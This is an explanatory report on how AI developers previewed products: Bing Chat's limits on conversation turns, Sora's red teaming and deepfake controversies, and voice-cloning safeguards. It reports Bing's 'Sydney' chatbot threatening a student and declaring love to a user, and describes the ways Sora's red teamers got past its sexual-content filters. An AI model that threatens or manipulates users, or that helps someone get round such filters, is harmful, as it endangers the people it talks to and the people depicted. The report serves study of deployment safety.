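Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, adding AI-written answers and a chat feature to its search engine (Microsoft, 2023). The preview at first covered only desktop computers, and people had to sign up for it, though everyone could try a limited number of queries (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft intended to reach millions of users within weeks. It admitted people from a waitlist and required them to sign in, which made it easier to act against anyone who broke the rules.

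Testers didn't know which model they were using. According to Fortune, Microsoft didn't confirm until mid-March that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for five weeks.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that people in more than 169 countries were testing the product and that 71% of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up. The answers were weak on very recent facts such as live sports scores. Microsoft planned to give the model four times as much source material for questions about exact figures, such as those in financial reports. Some people were using the chat for social entertainment, which the company had not fully foreseen, and a few sessions had lasted two hours. In conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside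 its "designed tone". Microsoft expected most people would never see this.

By then testers were publishing such replies. The best known came from a conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, which the newspaper put on its front page. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes replies that gave the chatbot's name as Sydney, an internal code name, declared love for Roose and claimed he was unhappily married. Other published replies threatened a student who had posted the chatbot's confidential instructions online.

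On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* defined a turn as one question from the user and one reply from Bing. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation. To justify the limit, Microsoft cited its own data, which showed that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

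The approval rating gave little warning because these very long conversations made up only 1% of the total. Even if every one of them had ended in abuse, the average over all conversations would have fallen by at most one percentage point. To see a fault that occurs only in long conversations, a developer has to look at them separately.

### Why long conversations changed the replies

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023), an account of the company's safety work, describes how the system combined each user message with recent conversation history, top search results and a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions on how to behave. The model then wrote a reply that fitted this combined text.

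As a conversation goes on, the instructions make up a smaller share of the model's input. If the instructions are 1,000 words long and each turn adds 200, the conversation is as long as the instructions after five turns and six times as long after 30. If the user has spent an hour asking about the chatbot's secret wishes, another dramatic confession fits most of the input. Each odd reply also becomes part of the input and makes the next one more likely.

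Microsoft's own explanations were that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up users' tone. Both are plausible, but Microsoft published no experiment that distinguished between them. The difference matters because a model that copies a user's tone can also go wrong in a short conversation with a determined user. Session length doesn't explain the threats to the student either, since Bing had searched the web and found posts about the leaked instructions.

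The turn limit was a quick remedy because it worked whichever explanation was right. Engineers only had to count turns and delete the history, without retraining the model or teaching a classifier to recognise every kind of hostility, and the change reached all users at once. The limit of five turns was also well below the 15 at which Microsoft had noticed trouble.

Besides limiting session length, the company restricted what Bing would discuss. Mollman found that when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Because both measures were in place, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shorter sessions.

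The limit also disrupted conversations that had been going well. Someone planning a trip or working through a technical problem had to restate everything after the fifth reply. Microsoft's 1% figure understates this disruption because it excludes conversations that ran past five turns but stopped short of 50 messages. Ordinary Bing searches also counted towards the daily total at first. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media, and gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning* mentioned users who wanted longer sessions back so that they could search more effectively.

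### Raising the limit

Microsoft started loosening the limit within five days. Its post *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* also announced a test of a setting for the tone of replies, from short and precise to long and chatty. Microsoft made some later changes without a blog post, and trade publications pieced them together from users and from executives' tweets. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* and *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* recorded two of them. Digital Trends (2023) covered the increase to ten turns. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* covered the next increase, which OnMSFT's *Microsoft ups Bing Chat’s daily chat turn limit to 150* (2023) dates to around 14 March.

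| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Microsoft's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit | |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Long sessions confused the model |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 | Users' feedback, and data on normal daily use |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Promised in the previous announcement |
| Early March | 8 | 100, then 120 | No blog post |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress" on quality |
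| About 14 March | 15 | 150 | Announced on Twitter |
| Later in the spring | 20 | 200 | A weekend test had gone well |

The increase to 15 turns matters most because it brought sessions back to the length at which the trouble had started. By then Microsoft must have been relying on changes to the model and its instructions instead of short sessions. It never published how often hostile replies occurred before and after each step, so its "steady progress" is hard to check. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* reported that Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, said the company had tried 20 turns over a weekend and that everything had appeared to work. That trial is better evidence, though two days is only long enough to catch common faults.

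Microsoft also had to monitor the limits it had set. In early March the session limit dropped from eight turns back to six by mistake. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, called the change a "regression".

Microsoft gradually relaxed the strict limit and relied more on other measures. It added a counter under each reply so that people could see when a session was about to end, and let them choose between the tone settings. Classifiers checked users' messages and Bing's replies, and when they flagged something, the system could withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Microsoft eventually allowed 30 turns per session and 300 per day.

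Access widened on a separate schedule. Fortune reported in mid-March that the chatbot was open to everyone, although Microsoft's April account still described a release through a waitlist. Microsoft formally dropped the waitlist in May, when it moved Bing from "Limited Preview to Open Preview".

### The earlier tests in Asia

Microsoft's executives defended the public preview as the only way to find such faults. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that they would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, had told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", as quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

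Microsoft's explanation of what went wrong weakens this defence. According to gHacks, the company admitted that its internal testers had missed the problem because their sessions were not usually "long or intricate". A developer can fix that by paying testers to talk to a chatbot for two hours. Microsoft also had reason to expect users to provoke the chatbot, because in 2016 Twitter users had got its chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day.

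Users outside Microsoft had already encountered the fault. The company had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, and MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023) relayed a report that public tests followed in a few countries. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, judged that the thread contained all the same misbehaviour that made headlines in February.

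Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* credits Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, with finding the thread. Schmidt believed that Microsoft had also tested the chatbot in Indonesia. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, though they closely resembled the later ones.

In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) found another forum user who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed. The customer service representative who answered the posts didn't seem to know what product they were about. Parakhin tweeted in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. The posts were few, but they were on Microsoft's official feedback site, and the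 representative's reply shows that the company had not told its support staff how to pass such reports on.

How serious a warning the posts were depends on which model the users were talking to. If it was an older one, Microsoft could reasonably have expected GPT-4 to behave differently. If it was an early GPT-4, users were complaining about nearly the same system that Microsoft launched 11 weeks later.

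In a 2024 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test used GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft started the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He had also heard that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after learning of Bing's strange behaviour. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the 2023 release.

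Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Shaw's denial looks doubtful. Later accounts say Microsoft added an early version of GPT-4 to the Indian test in late 2022 without the knowledge of OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the safety board's process in 2021 and that it covers models before their "first release or downstream deployment". A company can avoid such a review by treating a regional trial as a test rather than a release, much as Anthropic could decide when its reporting duty began because the word "public" was undefined.

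### Bard's waitlist

Google released Bard more slowly and disclosed less about it. It announced the chatbot on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's launch, and opened it first to a small group of trusted testers, according to the site Neuron Makers. Google started a public waitlist in March and ended it in May, when Bard opened in most of the world apart from the EU.

Little is public about what Google learned from those weeks. Google limited the length of Bard's conversations from the start, and may have learned to do so from Microsoft's preview. If so, Microsoft's published findings helped to protect Bard's testers by showing Google some of what it would otherwise have had to learn from its own preview. Both companies were also in a hurry. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described the competition after ChatGPT as "a race to the bottom".

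### A procedure for watching and responding

Before testing begins, a developer should decide what to monitor and what findings would lead it to act. The thresholds below are examples for a chatbot.

| Signal | Example threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to a user or encouragement of self-harm | One case, confirmed by someone who reads the conversation | Block that kind of reply and search the logs for others |
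| Classifier flags, counted separately for short and long sessions | Twice the usual daily number | Shorten sessions or clear the history sooner |
| Complaints to support staff, on forums and on social media, in every language of the preview | Two people independently describing the same behaviour | Try to reproduce it that day |
| Published tricks for getting round the rules | The first one that works | Block it and stop sending invitations |
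| Use beyond what the developer tested, such as two-hour sessions | 1% of conversations | Test that kind of use before admitting more people |

A threshold based on doubling works only if the usual number is fairly large. If ten flags a day is normal and they occur independently, chance alone will produce 20 or more about once every 290 days. If one a day is normal, chance will produce two or more about one day in four, and staff will soon stop paying attention. For rare events it is better to read every case.

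The engineer on duty should be able to tighten a limit at any hour without asking permission. A wrong decision then mildly inconveniences users for a day. Raising a limit should require a second person to agree, ideally someone whose job doesn't depend on the number of users. Support staff need a direct way to reach the engineer on duty, which the representative who answered the Indian complaint evidently lacked.

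Several remedies can take effect within hours: shortening sessions, changing the standing instructions, tightening classifiers, returning to an earlier version of the model, pausing invitations or shutting the feature down. Where possible, the developer should apply one at a time and record when it did so, so that it can tell which one worked. When people are at risk, it should apply several at once and then remove them one at a time.

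Deciding when to raise a limit is harder, because the limit removes the evidence the developer needs. Once every session stops at five turns, the logs contain no sixth turn to study. These steps get round the problem:

1. Simulate longer sessions first. Microsoft had a conversational program play the user, following templates written by experts, while GPT-4 labelled the results according to guidelines that staff had checked against human judgements. It updated its measurements whenever the product changed.
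2. Lift the limit for a small random share of users, much as OpenAI tried longer GPT-3 outputs with a few customers.
3. Compare only the sessions that go past the old limit. Before the cap, about 1% of Bing conversations reached 50 messages. By the rule of three, a developer needs 3,000 of those without an incident to show that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong, and ordinary use would take 300,000 conversations to supply them.
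4. Ask some testers to provoke the chatbot at the new length, since a random group may contain nobody as persistent as Roose.
5. Widen the new limit if the rate of bad replies stays below the figure chosen beforehand, and keep the old limit ready to restore with a single setting.

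## Previewing video generators that can depict real people

A preview of a video generator can end with satisfied testers and no complaints even if the product is very effective for abuse. The person who types the request usually gets the video they wanted. If it shows a classmate naked or an actor endorsing a scam, the harm falls on the person depicted and on viewers who believe it, who are unlikely to be among the testers. The person depicted may never learn that the video exists, and viewers who believe it have no reason to report it. By contrast, when Bing's chatbot threatened a student, the student could publish the reply and complain.

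Testers can also push a developer in the wrong direction. Visible watermarks, strict filters and bans on uploading photos of people inconvenience testers but mainly protect other people, so testers tend to ask for looser restrictions. OpenAI previewed its video generator, Sora, twice and ran into both problems.

### Sora's first preview

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 with sample videos but no public access, then spent ten months testing it with red teamers and invited artists. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), red teamers started with a version that lacked the planned safeguards. From September to December, testers in nine countries attacked successive versions with those safeguards and tested more than 15,000 generations.

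Testers found that a medical, science fiction or fantasy setting weakened Sora's filters against sexual content. They could also use the most worrying video from one round as the starting point for the next, eventually getting banned content that a single prompt could not produce. Sora's editing tools could also turn a harmless uploaded picture into a sexual, violent or deepfake video. OpenAI tightened its filters and blocklists in response.

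Over nine months, more than 300 artists in over 60 countries sent Sora more than 500,000 requests, an average of roughly 1,700 each. They told OpenAI that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so it let paying users download videos without one. Those files still carried C2PA metadata, a record of a file's origin that viewers don't see unless software displays it. Artists also valued being able to start a video from a photo of a real person, and their use persuaded OpenAI that a storytelling tool needed more freedom on sensitive subjects than ChatGPT. These are reasonable wishes for film-makers, but granting them reduces protection for people outside the test. The card describes no similar programme for people others might want to fake, such as actors or politicians.

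On 26 November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora protested by giving the public access to it through Hugging Face, as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. In their open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company valued at $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI suspended access for all the artists after three hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

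Payment is a matter of fairness, but the approval rule limited what OpenAI could learn from the preview. If a company checks each video before anyone outside sees it, it can't learn from the test how the public will react to the videos or where they will spread. The rule protected bystanders during the test, but it gave OpenAI little evidence about how the videos would affect them.

### The December 2024 launch

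OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced on 9 December that Sora was leaving its research preview. Adult subscribers to two ChatGPT plans could use it wherever ChatGPT was available, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The Decoder reported that Altman blamed AI regulation for the delay in the EU but did not name a particular rule.

OpenAI set its strictest limits for Sora on depictions of real people. Only a small pilot group could upload photos or videos of them, and even that group could not upload any showing minors. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) described the group as invited testers. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said it would monitor the limit and adjust its approach. Sora also rewrote users' prompts to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects generically.

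The system card reported how well some of the safeguards worked:

| Safeguard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for nudity and suggestive content | About 200 requests that broke the rules | Blocked 97.59% |
| Detection of realistic children in images | 1,589 images | Missed 34 |
| Filter for deceptive election content | About 500 machine-written prompts | Caught 98.23%; 88.8% of its flags were correct |
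| Filter for misuse of a person's likeness | No published test | No published result |

As with the attacks on Astra, a high block rate gives less protection against repeated attempts. Someone who tried 30 different prompts, each with the same independent chance of getting through, would have a 52% chance of at least one success. Building one video on another, as the red teamers did, could raise the odds further. The missing result in the last row matters most for bystanders, since a fake can seriously harm them without nudity.

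### The Sora 2 app and its consent controls

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a stronger video model that also generated sound, inside a social app with a feed of users' videos. Staff had used the app for a week, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* reported that colleagues were making new friends through it. A week of use among colleagues who had agreed to appear in one another's videos was very unlikely to reveal abuse.

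The Sora app opened by invitation in the United States and Canada. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that heavy users of the first Sora and subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan had priority, and that each new user received invitation codes for friends. OpenAI presented the invitations as a way to join with friends, though some users sold their codes.

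To appear in videos, users recorded themselves in the app, which checked their identity and captured their face and voice. OpenAI called the result a "cameo" and later a "character". OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that users decided who could use their character, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see and delete any video that included it, even other people's drafts. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) adds that the app was meant to block all other depictions of real people. It didn't accept uploaded videos, or uploaded images showing a photorealistic person.

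These controls worked best for people who had joined, because someone who had never opened the app received no notice if a fake got past the filters. The card's tests were also biased towards familiar harms. OpenAI blocked 98.4% of sexual content that used someone's likeness, but it published no figure for videos that put real people in other kinds of invented scenes.

### Dead celebrities, a living actor and SpongeBob

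Dead people cannot give consent through a system that requires them to record themselves. Sora users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. WYSU's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) described fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop and making racist remarks. King's daughter Bernice asked people to stop, as did Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams.

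These videos spread across social media while the app was still invitation-only, because people could watch them without an invitation. The rule didn't much limit the number of people making videos either. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025) reported that the app had passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT despite the restriction.

On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had blocked videos of King. OpenAI argued that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but accepted that families should have the final say. Fortune (2025) reported that authorised representatives could ask OpenAI not to use a person's likeness. The free speech argument has some force, because satire and historical drama depict the dead without permission. It is much weaker for a product that lets anyone make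 realistic, humiliating videos in minutes, and OpenAI gave way within weeks.

During the invitation phase, users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without permission. This was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI already had a rule against it. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that Cranston alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and that OpenAI apologised and promised stronger safeguards. Most people who find a fake of themselves have no union or agent to complain to the company for them.

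At launch, OpenAI treated copyrighted characters more loosely than living people, leaving rights holders to ask for removal. Users soon made a video of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs, and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated". Within days, Altman's *Sora update #1* promised rights holders more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He also wrote that people were making far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would have to find a way to make money from the videos.

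The basic problem with removal on request is that rights holders can't feasibly find every use of their material, as the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said in MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). *Forgiveness Before Permission*, on the University of Miami Law Review's site, made the same criticism of OpenAI's treatment of families and estates. An opt-in system moves the work to the developer, which can check a request before making the video.

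### What the first preview could have warned about

OpenAI learned from the 2024 preview how people could get round the filters on sexual content and how uploads of real people could become deepfakes. It used this knowledge when it launched Sora 2 with tight limits on uploads. The best-known complaints of October 2025 were about mockery, impersonation and copyright, not nudity.

The preview gave much less warning of those complaints. Its artists were professionals with reputations to protect, they had no public feed to compete in, and OpenAI approved what they shared. Altman told reporters that people had reacted differently to the real product than to the idea of it, according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. This partly supports the case for learning from release, but OpenAI had already thought of both risks, since the first Sora had rewritten prompts to remove public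 figures' names and make branded objects generic. OpenAI then launched Sora 2 with looser rules on characters, and a preview run under one set of rules is weak evidence about what will happen under another.

OpenAI also did not need a public release to find the remaining faults. A tester with a list of famous dead people and cartoon characters could have found them in an afternoon. The only thing hard to know in advance was how strongly the families and studios would react, and OpenAI could have asked them.

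### How Sora closed

At the end of October 2025, OpenAI temporarily dropped the invitation requirement in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and opened the app in three more countries. On 23 March 2026, it also relaxed its limits on depicting real people. Under the policy described in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that the people shown had consented. As with DALL·E 2, the software couldn't verify this declaration, but OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters.

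The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the end date for the app and website, and 24 September for developers' access. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to the computing power that Sora used during an industry-wide shortage, and reported that Sora's research team would turn to simulating the world for robotics. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) noted the growing criticism of deepfakes. The timing fits the computing explanation better, because a company closing a product over deepfakes would be unlikely to have allowed photos of other people the day before. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI meant to bring it back, and that its rivals Google and xAI had moved ahead in the meantime.

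Google had released its own generator, Veo, more gradually. It let selected creators try the first version in May 2024, with a waitlist for others, and a year later offered the third version first to American subscribers on its most expensive plan. In October 2024 Meta announced Movie Gen, which could put a person from a photo into a new video, but withheld it from the public. Meta said the model was too slow and expensive to release, so its decision is poor evidence of caution about deepfakes. In February 2026, soon after ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 in China, a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread worldwide. Hollywood studios objected much as they had to Sora 2 four months earlier, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's experience had already been front-page news, so ByteDance could have expected this reaction without a preview of its own.

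### The study of video deepfake abuse

Anyone can download some video models and run them without the developer's filters, so closed products such as Sora and Veo are only part of the problem. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these open-weight models people use for sexual content and what the models' developers had done to prevent it.

The study covered ten families of models from Hugging Face, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. It counted search results for each family on three general Reddit forums, three sexual ones, the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of Civitai's content. It treated a family as disproportionately used for sexual content if its share of the sexual results exceeded its share of the others.

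On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of results in sexual forums but 16% in general ones, and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% and 24%, respectively. On Civitai, the gap almost vanished, with Wan making up 94% of sexual videos and 91% of the rest. The study gives strong evidence that a few models dominate, but mixed evidence that they attract more sexual use than their general popularity would explain. It also relies on sexual content in general being a fair guide to videos of real people made without consent, which search counts can't confirm.

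The researchers also read the ten developers' technical reports. None mentioned releasing the model in stages or training it to resist sexual use, and only one described tests for sexual content in any detail. The researchers asked all ten developers for comment, and one replied briefly. Some developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

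The most useful comparison is with an older image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI removed adult material from the training data for version 2, but apparently not for the versions before and after it. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 modified models tagged as sexual that were based on version 1, 186 based on version 2 and 19,015 based on the next generation, SDXL. Part of the drop occurred because users abandoned version 2 altogether. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models fell from 0.49 for version 1 to 0.20 for version 2, then rose to 0.69 for SDXL. That is still a large effect for a change made before release, though the researchers note that differences in the models' design may also have contributed.

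Version 1 had gone through a beta test, but Stability AI reported no red teaming for sexual images of real people. Beta testers who use a product for enjoyment won't provide the evidence that red teaming would. Kamachee and colleagues recommend previewing a model on the developer's own servers before publishing its weights. However, keeping a model closed doesn't by itself prevent abuse. Users of xAI's Grok, which runs on the company's servers, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour during a wave of abuse that began in late December 2025.

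### Choosing how to protect people who are not users

| Choice | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the product back | All misuse of that product | Misuse of rival and downloadable models |
| Remove the feature | Most videos based on a real person's photo or name | Fakes that get past the filters |
| Require consent | Fakes of living people who haven't agreed | The dead, and users who lie about permission |
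| Mark the output | Some deception | Humiliation, and copies without the mark |
| Take videos down | Further spread on the developer's own service | Copies elsewhere, and harm already done |

Kamachee and colleagues argue that holding back a model helps even if someone else releases a similar one, which is the usual objection. They reason that extra effort deters many people, especially as many of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills. They compare this with online piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although pirated copies remained available. The analogy is imperfect because a single fake can ruin someone's life while a single pirated film costs a studio little, but it does show that partial barriers can have an effect.

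Removing the ability to depict real people costs less than verifying consent. OpenAI did this for developers who built on Sora 2. *Sora 2 API*, a discussion on the company's forum, quotes rules that barred all real people and rejected uploaded images with human faces. Film-makers and people who want to appear in their own videos lose a useful tool. Verified consent preserves much of that value and is a far stronger safeguard than a ticked box, because the person depicted has to take part. A developer still needs a separate rule for the dead, and the simplest is to block depictions of them until an estate agrees, with exceptions for documentary and satirical work that a person reviews.

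Marks help viewers who might otherwise think a video is real, but they wouldn't have helped the King or Williams families, who were upset by videos that many viewers knew were fake. OpenAI's use of visible marks changed with its users' wishes. In 2024 paying users could avoid them. At the September 2025 launch every video had one, and by March 2026 OpenAI promised them on "many" videos.

Takedowns work better if the developer searches for the videos itself. OpenAI had internal tools that could trace a video back to Sora, so it could have used one complaint to look for similar videos instead of waiting for the family to find each one. A developer should test this process during the preview, before any videos leave it. It can open a complaint form to people without accounts, plant fake videos of volunteers, and measure how long it takes to find and remove every copy on its service.

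The same volunteers can test the filters. Suppose an actors' union finds 100 members who agree to let red teamers try to fake them, and every attempt fails. By the rule of three, up to 3% of actors could still be exposed to the same attacks, so the developer would need more volunteers before promising performers that they were safe.

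## Previewing voice cloning and speech products

As with video generation, the people harmed by voice cloning are rarely among the testers. Developers once had to train a system separately for each speaker. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), they have since moved to "zero-shot" methods, in which a trained model copies a new voice from a short sample. Microsoft's VALL-E needed three seconds of speech (Chen, Liu and colleagues, *VALL-E 2*, 2024), so anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably supplied enough.

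Criminals use voice clones to pose as relatives in trouble. In October, Arshad (2026) described one such case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, and quoted a voice researcher's advice that families agree on a safe word. Impersonating a public figure can mislead far more people. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports that a magician made the recording for $150, using a cloning service from the start-up ElevenLabs that cost as little as $5 a month.

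Clones can also defeat the voice checks that some banks use to identify customers. The software converts each recording to a list of numbers and accepts the caller if the new list is close enough to the stored one. The security company Recorded Future warned in 2023 that cloning could get past such checks. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, say a bank's software would probably accept even some clones that sound like a different person to a human listener. They infer this from how developers train such software, and did not attack a real bank.

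People also often fail to tell cloned voices from real ones. Barrington and colleagues cloned 220 people with ElevenLabs and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who took the clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Another 300 listeners, asked whether single clips were real, recognised 61% of the clones and wrongly called about a third of the real voices fake. Tang and Groh's listeners matched a clone to its speaker 59% of the time and matched two genuine recordings of the same person 69% of the time, so the ten-point gap is a better guide to the clones' quality than the 59%. Neither study tested frightened listeners who already believed a relative was calling.

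### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and has never let the general public clone voices with it. The model takes a text and a 15-second sample of a speaker's voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how the speaker would say the text. Since the model doesn't need retraining for a new voice, the main control is over who supplies the sample.

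In September 2023 OpenAI used its Voice Engine model to give ChatGPT a voice, working with professional actors. In November it offered developers six preset voices, each based on an actor's 15-second sample. Late that year it began letting a small group of trusted partners make custom voices, a test it announced on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*.

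OpenAI's Voice Engine partners included HeyGen, which translated customers' videos into other languages in their own voices, and Livox, which makes communication devices for people who can't speak. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Partners needed the original speaker's explicit consent and had to tell audiences that the voices were AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI monitored use and watermarked the audio so that it could trace clips back to Voice Engine.

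These conditions protected bystanders, as the approval rule for Sora's artists did, but they also limited what the test could reveal, in this case about fraud. None of the partners OpenAI named was a bank or a phone company. A bank could have cloned the voices of consenting staff and tried to log in to their accounts to test whether its voice check was still safe. A commentator for GZERO Media objected that nobody needed a limited test to understand the risks, since criminals were already imitating children's voices to get money from parents. The commentator was right about the main risks, but the test was more useful for finding out what legitimate users wanted and whether they could work under the consent rules.

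OpenAI wanted two safeguards in place before any company released such technology widely. One was a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice. The other was a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also encouraged four steps by society at large:

- Banks and others should phase out voice checks as security for accounts and sensitive information.
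- Policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices.
- The public should learn what AI can do, including how it can deceive.
- Developers should speed up work on tracing where audio and video come from.

OpenAI did not make these steps conditions for ending the preview, or say how it would measure when society had done enough. It promised only a more informed decision about "whether and how" to release the technology. Progress on the steps has been partial. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted that the US Federal Communications Commission had already made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024. But Tang and Groh wrote in November 2026 that voice checks were still widely used for financial accounts.

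OpenAI now offers voice cloning under the name Custom Voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access", but only for "eligible customers", who had to go through OpenAI's sales staff. On 10 September 2026, almost two and a half years after the March 2024 announcement, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still told developers to contact sales about eligibility.

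Under OpenAI's current instructions, the speaker must record a set sentence of consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample. This is close to the first safeguard OpenAI had called for. The instructions don't mention a no-go list. OpenAI has given all developers access to the part of the product that doesn't need anyone's recording. They can create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", but must not ask for an imitation of a named person.

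### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

Controlling who supplies the voice sample works less well when a model processes speech as well as producing it. ChatGPT's first voice feature turned the user's speech into text before the language model processed it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024, processed the sound directly, so every voice conversation gave the model a sample of the user's voice. In testing, it occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked.

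OpenAI had promised to start releasing GPT-4o's voice mode within weeks of demonstrating it. On 25 June it postponed the start by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", according to VentureBeat. It planned to admit a small group of paying subscribers first and the rest in the autumn. TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* quoted a warning that the dates depended on meeting OpenAI's "high safety and reliability bar", which the company did not define. The test began at the end of July, and most subscribers got the feature in late September.

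OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, worked on the model between early March and late June.

| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | An early model, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | A model with early safeguards, including some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safeguards, in longer conversations |
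| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in the iPhone app, talking in real time |

Only the last phase of testing came close to what customers would experience. For many of its own measurements, OpenAI used Voice Engine to turn written test questions into speech. This let the company reuse existing tests, but it acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent background noise or people talking over each other.

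To stop the model from using unauthorised voices, OpenAI trained it to speak only in preset voices recorded with actors. OpenAI also added a classifier that compares the voice with the chosen preset while the model is talking, and cuts off the reply if they don't match. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Of the conversations it flagged, 96% of those in English and 95% of those in other languages contained one. OpenAI called the remaining risk "minimal".

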